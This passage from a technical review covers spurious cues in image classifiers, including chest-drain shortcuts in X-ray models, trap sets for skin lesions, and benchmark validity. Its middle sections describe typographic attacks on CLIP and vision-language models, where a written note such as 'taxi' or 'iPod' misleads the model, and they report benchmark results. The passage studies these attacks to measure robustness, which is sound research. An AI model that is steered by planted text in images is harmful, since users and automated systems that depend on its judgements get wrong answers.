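If both groups had been compared with the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91. The reported overall AUC is 0.87, which suggests that the comparison sets differed. That makes the size of the gap between the two groups harder to interpret.

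The comparison is also between different patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected better results on images with drains partly because those images were labelled more accurately, so some of the gap may not come from the network detecting the drain.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence that networks use chest drains as a cue for pneumothorax. It found that a network was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, even among X-rays labelled as having no pneumothorax. A difference in how visible the pneumothorax is can't easily explain the result in these conflict images. But a patient with a drain may still have other signs of a recent pneumothorax, which the network could be detecting. Editing the drain out of an X-ray and leaving the rest unchanged would be a more direct test.

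### Trap sets

Medical images are difficult to edit convincingly, especially when hair, gel bubbles or a ruler lie across a lesion. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models* (2020), Bissoto et al. instead sorted existing, unedited photographs into "trap sets". Artefacts such as rulers correlate more strongly with the diagnosis in the training set than they naturally do, and the correlation is reversed in the test set.

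Networks did very well on the training and validation sets but much worse on the test set. A training method meant to remove their dependence on artefacts helped little.

A later paper, *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022), reports an AUC of 0.58 for standard training on the strongest version of the trap. Group DRO, with groups based on the artefacts, reached 0.68. Altering the test pictures as well raised the AUC to 0.74, so training accounted for only part of the improvement.

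An AUC of 0.58 is poor but above chance, unlike the score of Palepu and Beam's network with reversed watermarks, so the skin networks were probably still using the lesion to some extent. The artefacts are also weaker cues than a watermark designed to match the label.

Sorting whole photographs makes it hard to isolate the effect of an artefact. If one clinic uses rulers more often than another, moving the pictures with rulers also moves that clinic's cameras, lighting and patients, so the fall in performance can't be attributed to the ruler alone. Trap sets also deliberately exaggerate the correlation in training. Their scores measure how badly a network can fail when artefacts are strong cues, which may be much worse than its performance with the original data.

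### Marks that nobody suspects

Researchers must already suspect a letter or ruler before they think to swap the letter or sort pictures by their rulers. Explanation methods are supposed to help them find such markers earlier. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, used maps that highlighted the letters, then tested the letters' effect by swapping them. But they knew that their data came from two sources, so they already had good reason to look for differences.

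Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well explanations reveal a network's reliance on an artefact in the harder case, where the user does not know what the artefact is. They added artefacts to training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They then assessed three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, concept methods like TCAV, and rankings of the training images that influenced an answer.

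None of the three was effective when the user did not know the artefact, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also caused false alarms by suggesting that a network relied on an artefact when it did not. A hospital that finds a highlighted letter on a map therefore still has to change the letter to test whether the network relies on it. A map with nothing suspicious on it also does not guarantee that the network is sound.

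*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations may detect unknown cues. Its evaluation method builds on that of Adebayo and colleagues, who compared explanations for networks that rely on a spurious cue with explanations for networks that don't. This is a sensible way to rank explanation methods, but a hospital with one finished network has no clean network for comparison.

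Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noticed the drains without a saliency map, when a radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and saw that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The researchers then tried to automate the search. They clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal activity and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, although the clustering had no information about drains. The same procedure was of little use on a set of bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%).

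If the letters are perfectly correlated with the label, a network that reads them makes no mistakes on the usual test set. The radiologist and the clustering method then have no mistakes to examine.

Zech and colleagues found that a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency X-rays had inverted colours and distinctive text indicating the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the text was a possible cue for the disease within a single hospital. The researchers noticed these differences only when they reviewed the images by hand.

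### Text burned into scans

Ultrasound machines often write text into the image itself, where it stays when someone exports the scan. *Ultrasound-Based Prediction of Cirrhosis Decompensation Using Large-Scale Computer Vision Models* (2026) describes a system that uses this text as part of a procedure for filtering out irrelevant images. The system enlarges each scan to three times its size, applies character recognition to the areas where text usually appears, and extracts the names of organs. If a simple text reader can find an organ's name, a classifier trained on the same scans may be able to use it too.

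In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Models for Cardiac Ultrasound View Classification*, Megahed (2026) removes text and markers from the images before training. The dataset has 37,736 heart scans of a phantom, an artificial model of the body, and the task is to recognise the view. The procedure blacks out everything outside the fan-shaped scan area, then finds coloured annotations inside that area and fills them in. This cleaning is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't measure how much a network would have relied on the marks. A filter based on colour could also miss white or grey lettering on the scan itself.

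*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists text annotations and patient position among the cues that networks can learn by mistake. Its software, AutoQC, checks large collections before training and suggests a subset for a person to review. Reviewing a subset is more practical than reading through 100,000 X-rays, but the reviewer still has to recognise a mark as a possible cue.

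Current medical models often accept written questions as well as images. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that these models' average scores conceal failures on particular diagnoses. It sorts the results by diagnosis, not by visual subgroups such as patients with and without drains. To check its main result, it uses a set of X-rays on which a radiologist has outlined every pneumothorax pixel by pixel. With outlines like these, a researcher could also test the effect of drains directly by covering the trapped air, leaving the drain visible and checking whether the model still reports a pneumothorax. Covering an equally large patch elsewhere in the image would serve as a control.

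## Written words and models trained on captioned images

Unlike the networks in the medical studies, which learned from images labeled with diagnoses, CLIP learned from images with captions from the web. Although no experimenter tied written words to labels, CLIP tends to identify an object by whatever word is written next to it.

### Why captions reward reading

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that each picture's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Captions serve as the labels, in place of a fixed list, and anything in the picture that helps to find the right caption is a cue.

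Writing in a photograph is often a very good clue to its caption. If a photograph shows a shop with BAKERY over the door and its caption is "our local bakery", a model can match the two by recognising the bread in the window or by reading the sign. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suggest that CLIP confuses words with objects because text on products, signs and labels often appears beside the thing it names. The paper gives example photographs but no count of how common such pictures are, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

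If they are right, this is a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. Recognizing written words in pictures helps CLIP match the pictures with captions, so retraining it on similar data should produce another model that recognizes written words.

### How a word changes the answer

In zero-shot classification, a developer uses CLIP as a classifier without training it on any labelled pictures. To tell clocks from taxis, the developer first writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and runs both through the text encoder. (Researchers often write several captions for each class and average their vectors.) The image encoder then turns the picture into a vector *v*. For each class vector *t*, the developer computes the cosine similarity

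cos(*v*, *t*) = *v* · *t* / (|*v*| |*t*|)

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The class with the highest similarity is the answer. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant, about 100 in OpenAI's models. With two classes, this gives

P(clock) = 1 / (1 + e^(−100*d*))

where *d* is the similarity to the clock caption minus the similarity to the taxi caption.

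Suppose a picture of a clock has a similarity of 0.27 to the clock caption and 0.20 to the taxi caption, which gives "clock" a probability of 99.9%. If someone sticks a note saying "taxi" beside the clock, the similarities become 0.25 and 0.27, and the probability of "clock" falls to 12%. The picture still matches the clock caption almost as well as before, but the word has moved *v* towards the taxi caption. A small shift is enough because small differences in similarity decide the answer.

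Materzyńska and colleagues ran two experiments that help to explain the shift. In the first, they used only the image encoder to match photographs with pictures of printed class names. The encoder found the right name for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs (chance is 0.1%) and 15.6% of photographs of places (chance is about 0.3%). It therefore puts the printed word "playground" somewhat closer to photographs of playgrounds than to other photographs. In the second, CLIP matched pictures of printed strings with the same strings as text, choosing from 20,000. It was right for 76.4% of real words and 61.8% of random letter strings. Most of those random strings were probably not in CLIP's training data, so it must be able to match spelling without relying on meaning. Both abilities can link a note that reads "taxi" to the class name, which has the same spelling and meaning.

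### From an apple to 180 photographs

In March 2021, two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI reported that written words could mislead the model. The article by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, calls this a typographic attack. According to its credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that words could mislead it. In the best-known example, quoted in HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021), CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod after the researchers put a label saying "iPod" on it.

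OpenAI's researchers attributed typographic attacks on CLIP to "multimodal neurons", internal units that respond to the same idea in different forms. OpenAI's summary of the work describes one that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding that string to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Spelling can't explain this mistake, because "$$$" shares no letters with "piggy bank". These examples show that typographic attacks can work, but not how often.

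Materzyńska and colleagues measured this a year later with 180 photographs of 20 objects, each photograph showing one of eight misleading words. CLIP named the right object in 49.4% of them. They then trained a linear projection, which reduces CLIP's 512-number vectors to 256 numbers, to keep information about objects and discard information about spelling. Accuracy rose to 77.2%, although they had trained it only on pictures with computer-generated text.

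The projection lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 56.7% to 50.4% when the pictures had no added text, but raised it from 33.0% to 40.6% when each picture had a random word or letter string on it. A random string hardly ever names one of the 1,000 classes, so text that points to no label can lower the original CLIP's accuracy by more than 20 points, partly by covering the picture and perhaps partly by moving the picture's vector away from every class name.

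### Handwritten notes with a control

The 180 photographs had no matching set with the words removed. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger dataset that includes one. Nine people photographed everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases.

The researchers made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they digitally put the word back in a standard typeface. The blank note works as a neutral-overlay control because it hides exactly as much of the scene as the written one. It doesn't control for the presence of lettering, which Teker and colleagues did by using scrambled colour words.

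For each photograph, the model chose between the object's name and the word on the note. Random guessing would score 50%, and a lower score means the model picked the word more often than the object's name. The table shows some of the 99 models of this type. SigLIP, a later model, also learns to match pictures with text but uses a different loss function.

| Model | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
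|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

Across all 99 models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by about 26 points on average and the digital word by about 36. OpenAI's original models did especially badly, so results for "CLIP" depend heavily on whose version was tested. Larger notes lowered accuracy more, but model size made no noticeable difference to vulnerability.

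This test is hard because there are only two options and the misleading word is always one of them. If the model were choosing from 100 classes that didn't include "taxi", the same note might do less harm, or it might push the model towards "car".

For models like CLIP, digital text is better described as a harsher version of the handwriting test, although Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that it is a reliable substitute. Among models that scored above 90% with blank notes, the handwritten word misled the model on about 359 photographs on average. The digital word misled it on 341 of those and another 154.

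### Training data and the ability to read

Models with the same design can differ widely in how well they handle images with handwritten words. The researchers compared versions of ViT-B/16 given the same amount of training on differently filtered subsets of one large pool of web images. With handwritten words, a version trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.7%, while one trained only on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. With blank notes, both scored about 98%.

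Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed on the weakness of the model behind it, OpenAI's CLIP. This could happen if CLIP rates pictures highly when their writing repeats the caption, since the filter would then keep more of them. That would support the idea that these models learn to read from captions, although the study doesn't count such pictures.

In the full results, a ViT-B/32 trained on about 128 million captioned pictures (counting repeats) scored 89.8% with blank notes and 90.6% with handwritten words, so the words did not lower its score. Another ViT-B/32, trained on about 13 billion pictures from the same family of datasets, scored 98.9% with blank notes but 79.3% with handwritten words. The first model probably had little ability to recognise written words. More training made the second one better at recognising objects, but also allowed written words to mislead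 it. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, the word became a more available cue.

This complicates comparisons between datasets. With handwritten words, the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B scored 69.2% and the one trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.7%, but the LAION-2B model also had about 27 times as much training.

Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches. In the comparison of models trained on LAION-2B, those with smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, and smaller patches may make small letters easier to read. The evidence is rough, because the models also differ in size and the largest, ViT-bigG/14, does better than its patch size would suggest.

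### A model trained without captions

If captions teach a model to read, a model trained on pictures alone should be less vulnerable. *SwordBench* includes a comparison with DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions or labels. DINOv2 has no text encoder and can't do zero-shot classification, so the researchers kept each image encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on its vectors, using ten ImageNet classes.

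The experimenters also wrote the correct class name across each training picture to make the classifiers more sensitive to text. This tied the words to the labels, unlike in SCAM. They then tested the classifiers on pictures with the wrong word written on them.

| Picture | Word on it | Change with CLIP | Change with SigLIP | Change with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | husky | −42 points | −16 points | 0 |
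| Goldfish | church | −24 points | −12 points | 0 |

The researchers chose these two pairs because the words reduced accuracy so much, so the figures don't describe a typical wrong word. Each class has only 50 test pictures, so adding the word made CLIP recognize 21 fewer cats and SigLIP 8 fewer.

They hypothesize that DINOv2 never learned to attend to text because it was trained without captions. The linear model makes this plausible. Word and object were completely correlated in the classifiers' training pictures, so a classifier should rely on whichever affects the encoder's vectors more. If the word barely affects DINOv2's vectors, *B* is close to zero and the classifier uses the object.

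The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of captions, because the three encoders were also trained on different pictures and the CLIP version is larger than the other two. A stronger test would be to train one design on the same pictures with and without captions. Training without captions also doesn't protect a model from overlays in general, since an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 learned to associate Chinese watermarks with cartons. DINOv2 may be insensitive to English words but still respond to a coloured patch or a hospital's metal token.

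*SwordBench* mainly compares ways of finding a cue's direction in an encoder's vectors, so that a developer can remove it as P-ClArC does. For SigLIP, a linear classifier trained to detect watermarks found a direction that identified them well, but removing it left 39% of the damage to cats and 69% of the damage to goldfish. LAT, which takes the main direction of the differences between the same pictures with and without a watermark, found a direction that was much worse at detecting watermarks. Yet removing that direction left only 4% of the damage to cats and 15% of the damage to goldfish. The best direction for detecting an overlay is not always the best one to remove. With so few test pictures, though, these percentages correspond to a handful of cats and goldfish.

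### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model such as GPT-4o takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Many open ones connect an existing image encoder to a language model. Westerhoff and colleagues tested about eleven vision-language models on the same photographs. They asked each model what the picture showed and offered the object and the written word as options (a) and (b). In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters.

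| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
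| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. The scores also varied widely. The handwritten word lowered GPT-4o's score by less than 3 points, while the 12B version of Gemma 3 did little better than guessing.

The order of the options may be a weakness of the test. In the prompt the researchers published, option (a) is the object and option (b) is the misleading word. If they used this order throughout, a model that defaults to "(a)" would look more robust than it is.

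Larger models seem to do better, but not consistently. The largest versions of LLaVA and Gemma 3 did far better than the smaller ones, but LLaVA did not improve from 7B to 13B, nor did Gemma 3 from 4B to 12B. The 90B Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the 34B LLaVA. Besides being larger, the 34B LLaVA uses a different language model (Yi) from the 13B version (Vicuna).

All the LLaVA models use the same OpenAI ViT-L/14 encoder that scored only 33.9% in zero-shot classification. The 34B version reached 84.9%, so the encoder's output must still contain enough information to identify most of the objects, even with the word present. Zero-shot classification fails because it only compares similarities, whereas a language model can apparently learn to distinguish a clock beside the word "taxi" from a taxi.

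Westerhoff and colleagues found no benefit from training a 7B LLaVA with a more robust encoder. On its own, this encoder loses only 25 points to handwritten words, compared with 65 for the usual one. The new model fell from 89.7% with blank notes to 45.5% with handwritten words, while the original fell from 97.2% to 54.7%. The drop was about the same size, and the new model was worse in both conditions. They tried only one small language model and did not tune the settings, so a more careful combination might work better.

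Models that read text better don't necessarily make more mistakes. The larger LLaVA models also scored higher on tests of reading text in pictures. Among the CLIP models, learning to read seemed to cause the mistakes, but a model that reads well and also tracks where the text is can treat it as text. The evidence is mixed, since Westerhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models that read better were more vulnerable.

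### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model not to rely on the writing in the image. Westerhoff and colleagues added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their prompt, and the models' vulnerability hardly changed. This is a fairly weak test of instructions, because the sentence doesn't explain what a typographic attack is or tell the model what to do instead.

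A more detailed instruction helped with another kind of cue, natural objects or settings that mislead models. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 photographs with such cues in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. For example, a model may answer that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. The researchers compared three prompts, which asked the model to answer directly, to reason step by step first, or to describe any misleading features and then answer without relying on them.

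| Model | Direct | Step by step | Describe misleading features first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% |

Guessing would give 40.7%. Step-by-step reasoning helped only GPT-4o, which got 11 more photographs right. The detailed warning helped all three models and lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary pictures by only 2 points. A similar prompt might help with misleading notes too, but these photographs don't test that.

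The low scores don't show that natural cues mislead models more than written words do, because the researchers built the collection from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. That guarantees a poor score for GPT-4o and makes one likely for similar models. SCAM's photographers didn't select their pictures for errors. The computer-generated pictures in SpuriVerse, which show the same misleading features in new scenes, are a somewhat fairer comparison. GPT-4o got 47.2% of these right, against 82.2% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Evidently, GPT-4o can still rely on misplaced objects such as ski poles, even though it almost always ignores misplaced notes.

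### When the word is the right answer

Reading a label is often the best way to identify something. Salt and sugar look alike in a photograph, and a closed tin looks the same whatever is inside. A model that ignored all writing would do badly at sorting medicines or packaged groceries.

The word deserves more weight when the rest of the picture is less clear. Suppose a tin's shape makes corn four times as likely as peas, but its label reads PEAS, and such labels are right 19 times out of 20. The odds are then 19 to 4 in favour of peas, so following the word is sensible. If a picture makes a clock 10,000 times as likely as a taxi, an equally reliable label reading "taxi" still leaves the odds at more than 500 to 1 in favour of the clock.

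SCAM's photographs are mostly of the second kind. Models score 97% to 99% on many of them with a blank note, so the objects are easy to recognise. If the question is what object the picture shows, following the word is therefore nearly always a mistake. There may be a few exceptions, because the objects include jars and canisters, and the words include "honey", "salt" and "lentils". If one of these words appeared beside a jar, a person might reasonably take it for an ordinary label. As with HappyFaces, they couldn't tell from the picture alone whether the intended answer was "jar" or "honey".

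Road signs make the distinction harder, because the writing is part of the object. SCAM includes words such as "no left turn" because they matter to self-driving cars. A car should obey them on an official sign and ignore them on a sticky note, so its vision system has to identify what the words are written on as well as read them. Materzyńska and colleagues' projection, which deletes information about spelling, would remove the ability to read either one. Testing whether a model uses writing sensibly would require both photographs in which the label is the only evidence, such as closed tins, and photographs of plainly visible objects with the wrong word.

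## What a score on a conflict test set can and cannot show

A classifier can do badly on conflict images without using the overlay as a cue. The letters may hide part of the face, or the classifier may classify faces poorly with or without them. Researchers can usually tell these cases apart, but they need more than a single score to do it.

### Three ways to score 55%

Here are invented accuracies for three classifiers that sort faces into two equally common classes.

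| Classifier | Word removed | Neutral word | Randomised word | Reversed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the word | 90% | 88% | 55% | 12% |
| Confused by covered pixels | 90% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Never learned the expression | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

All three classifiers score 55% on the randomised test. The word-follower scores 98% on agreeing images and 12% on conflict images, while the other two do equally badly on both. The word-follower looks like a good classifier when the word is removed or replaced with a neutral one. Those two tests are needed to tell the other classifiers apart, though, since both score 55% when the word is reversed.

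Real classifiers can have several of these faults at once. For example, a starved network may classify by the word and also have learned nothing about the face.

With two balanced classes, a score far below 50% is strong evidence by itself that the model is following a misleading cue. If the overlay only hid the content, or the model didn't recognize it, accuracy would fall towards the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing on 100 images gives about 50 right answers, with a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 12 would be very unlikely. This reasoning doesn't work with 1,000 classes, because guessing is right only 0.1% of the time and almost any drop in accuracy could come from confusion. This is one reason why part of ResNet-50's drop on ImageNet-W remains unexplained.

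*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reports a similar contrast for hair colour. A model trained only on people with black hair became less confident when tested only on people with grey hair. When hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the test reversed the correlation, the model's predictions reversed too.

If researchers collect conflict images instead of editing existing ones, the new images may also be harder to classify for other reasons. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a "confusion score", computed from a model's class probabilities, and attributes much of the accuracy lost on shifted test sets to their larger share of confusing images. Spurious cues could still contribute to the loss, because an image can be confusing when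 it contains a cue for another class, such as a sea background that suggests a ship. Adding an overlay to the same photographs avoids the problem of collecting harder images, since the content stays the same.

### Accuracy on the line

Many robustness tests use data from a new source, such as another hospital, without controlling what has changed. In 2021, *Accuracy on the Line* reported that in such tests, models that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose.

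The formal definition uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. A set of models is on the line if there are a number *a* and a small ε such that, for every model,

|Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − *a*Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε

With *a* = 2 and ε = 0, a model that scores 97.7% on familiar data scores 84.1% on shifted data, and one that scores 84.1% on familiar data scores 69.1% on shifted data. If *a* is negative, models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

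Many researchers took the positive pattern as a sign that harmful spurious cues are rare. If such cues were common, models that relied on them would score higher on familiar data and lower on shifted data, which should break the pattern.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern may instead come from a fault in the benchmarks. A shifted test set can differ from the training data in many ways and still leave the spurious cue useful. They call such a benchmark misspecified because it is supposed to test reliance on the cue and doesn't.

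### How far the correlation has to change

In Coloured MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on the training data, and one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in a shifted test set, the colour classifier is still more accurate, by 80% to 75%. It becomes less accurate than the shape classifier only when colour matches the label less than 75% of the time.

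*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example of this problem. The baseline methods kept high accuracy on two of the dataset's three usual parts and did poorly only on the one with reversed colours. When the researchers added another part with mostly reversed colours, the methods' worst result moved much closer to their typical one. Adding a part where colour matched the label 70% of the time did not close the gap.

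Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a spurious cue. Their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in words: the correlation must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

A simple case with two noisy cues shows why there is a threshold. Let the content have strength *m*, and let the overlay have strength *s* in training and *s*′ in the test, each with independent normal noise of variance 1. A classifier that uses only the content has accuracy Φ(*m*) on both. The most accurate classifier for the training distribution weights the cues by *m* and *s*, and its test accuracy is

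Φ((*m*² + *ss*′) / √(*m*² + *s*²))

It does worse than the content classifier exactly when

*s*′ < *m*(√(*m*² + *s*²) − *m*) / *s*

For *m* = 1 and *s* = 2, the threshold is about 0.62.

| Overlay strength in the test | Uses both cues | Uses only the content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.62 | about 84% | 84.1% |
| 0 (randomised) | 67.3% | 84.1% |
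| −2 (reversed) | 9.0% | 84.1% |

Halving the overlay's strength lowers the score of the classifier that uses it by almost 8 points, but that classifier still scores higher than the other one. A benchmark with this shift would therefore rank it as more robust.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still showed the "accuracy on the line" pattern. They suggest building better datasets by looking for events that naturally change a correlation, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) repeats their advice to prefer benchmarks without the pattern and to avoid averaging results across datasets.

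A benchmark with accuracy on the line can still be useful for other purposes. If its shift resembles the one expected in deployment, a cue that still helps under that shift may be harmless. But a good score on the benchmark is little evidence of how the model would perform if the cue reversed.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on conflict images that are already in the test set. Suppose a tenth of the test images are conflict images. A model that gets 95% of the agreeing images and 20% of the conflict images right averages 87.5%. A model that gets 85% and 80% right averages 84.5%. The model that relies more on the overlay has the higher average, although it is 60 percentage points worse on conflict images.

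With a different group of co-authors, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such images without knowing the cue. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying their design, starting parameters and training settings, and recorded which shifted test images each model got right. OODSelect then gives every image *j* a selection value *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values to minimise

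corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ(*S* − Σⱼ *s*ⱼ)²

The correlation is computed across models after the Φ⁻¹ transformation. The other term keeps the number of selected images close to a chosen size *S*. The researchers measured the final correlation on models held out of the search, to check that a subset did not just reflect quirks of the models used to find it.

The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

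| Dataset | Task | Shifted test images | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | toxic comments (text) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | tumour or normal tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
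| Terra Incognita | wildlife | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 over the subset. The models had trained on four collections, and the test images came from a fifth. X-rays without a finding were about equally common in the subset (39%) and the full set (38%), so the subset does not just contain more of the class that better models get wrong. The two sets differed significantly in patients' sex and race and in the presence of support devices. Support devices are a plausible cue, given the earlier results on chest drains, but the difference doesn't prove that the models used them.

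Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the images that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude from this that OODSelect is not merely finding hard or mislabelled images. The argument is convincing for hard images but less so for mislabelled ones. If an image has the wrong label, a good model will be marked wrong on it more often than a bad one, which produces a negative correlation without any spurious cue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can turn the usual positive correlation negative.

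The subset sizes are also easy to misread. OODSelect uses average accuracy over the subset, so it can include many images on which all the models do about equally well and still keep the correlation negative. A subset containing 77% of the X-rays therefore doesn't show that better models do worse on each of those X-rays.

Zero-shot models such as CLIP, which classify images without being trained specifically on these datasets, had positive correlations on the subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against calling this robustness, because the "familiar" images may have been as new to these models as the other set, or both sets may have been in their web data.

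### Do the benchmarks agree?

A training method that does well on one conflict test often does not do well on others, so a high score on one test does not show a general resistance to spurious cues. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies. Across methods, results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts, were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

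Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with similar ones about which methods are best. To define "similar", they introduce a number *K*, which compares a standard model with one trained to give small groups more weight:

*K* = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | standard model)]

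*K* is high when discouraging the model from using the spurious cue makes the worst group much easier to predict. It depends on whether the model can use the cue, unlike a count of how often cue and label coincide. For example, a network that sees only greyscale images can't use the colours in Coloured MNIST, however well they match the labels.

| Benchmark | *K* | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
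|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others falls as the difference between their *K* values grows, so higher is better. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, fails all three requirements. MultiNLI fails only the third, and Bell and colleagues point out that its makers never intended it as a test of spurious correlations.

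The researchers recommend that developers compute *K* for their own data and use whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest *K*. The method chosen this way was best, or tied for best, on five of eight test datasets, but the gains were small. Compared with always using Group DRO, which had the highest average over all benchmarks, this approach raised worst-group accuracy by about 0.3 points on average and lowered it by 3.6 points on one dataset. One of the clearer successes was Waterbirds, whose closest match was a copy of Waterbirds that the researchers had made with city and country backgrounds.

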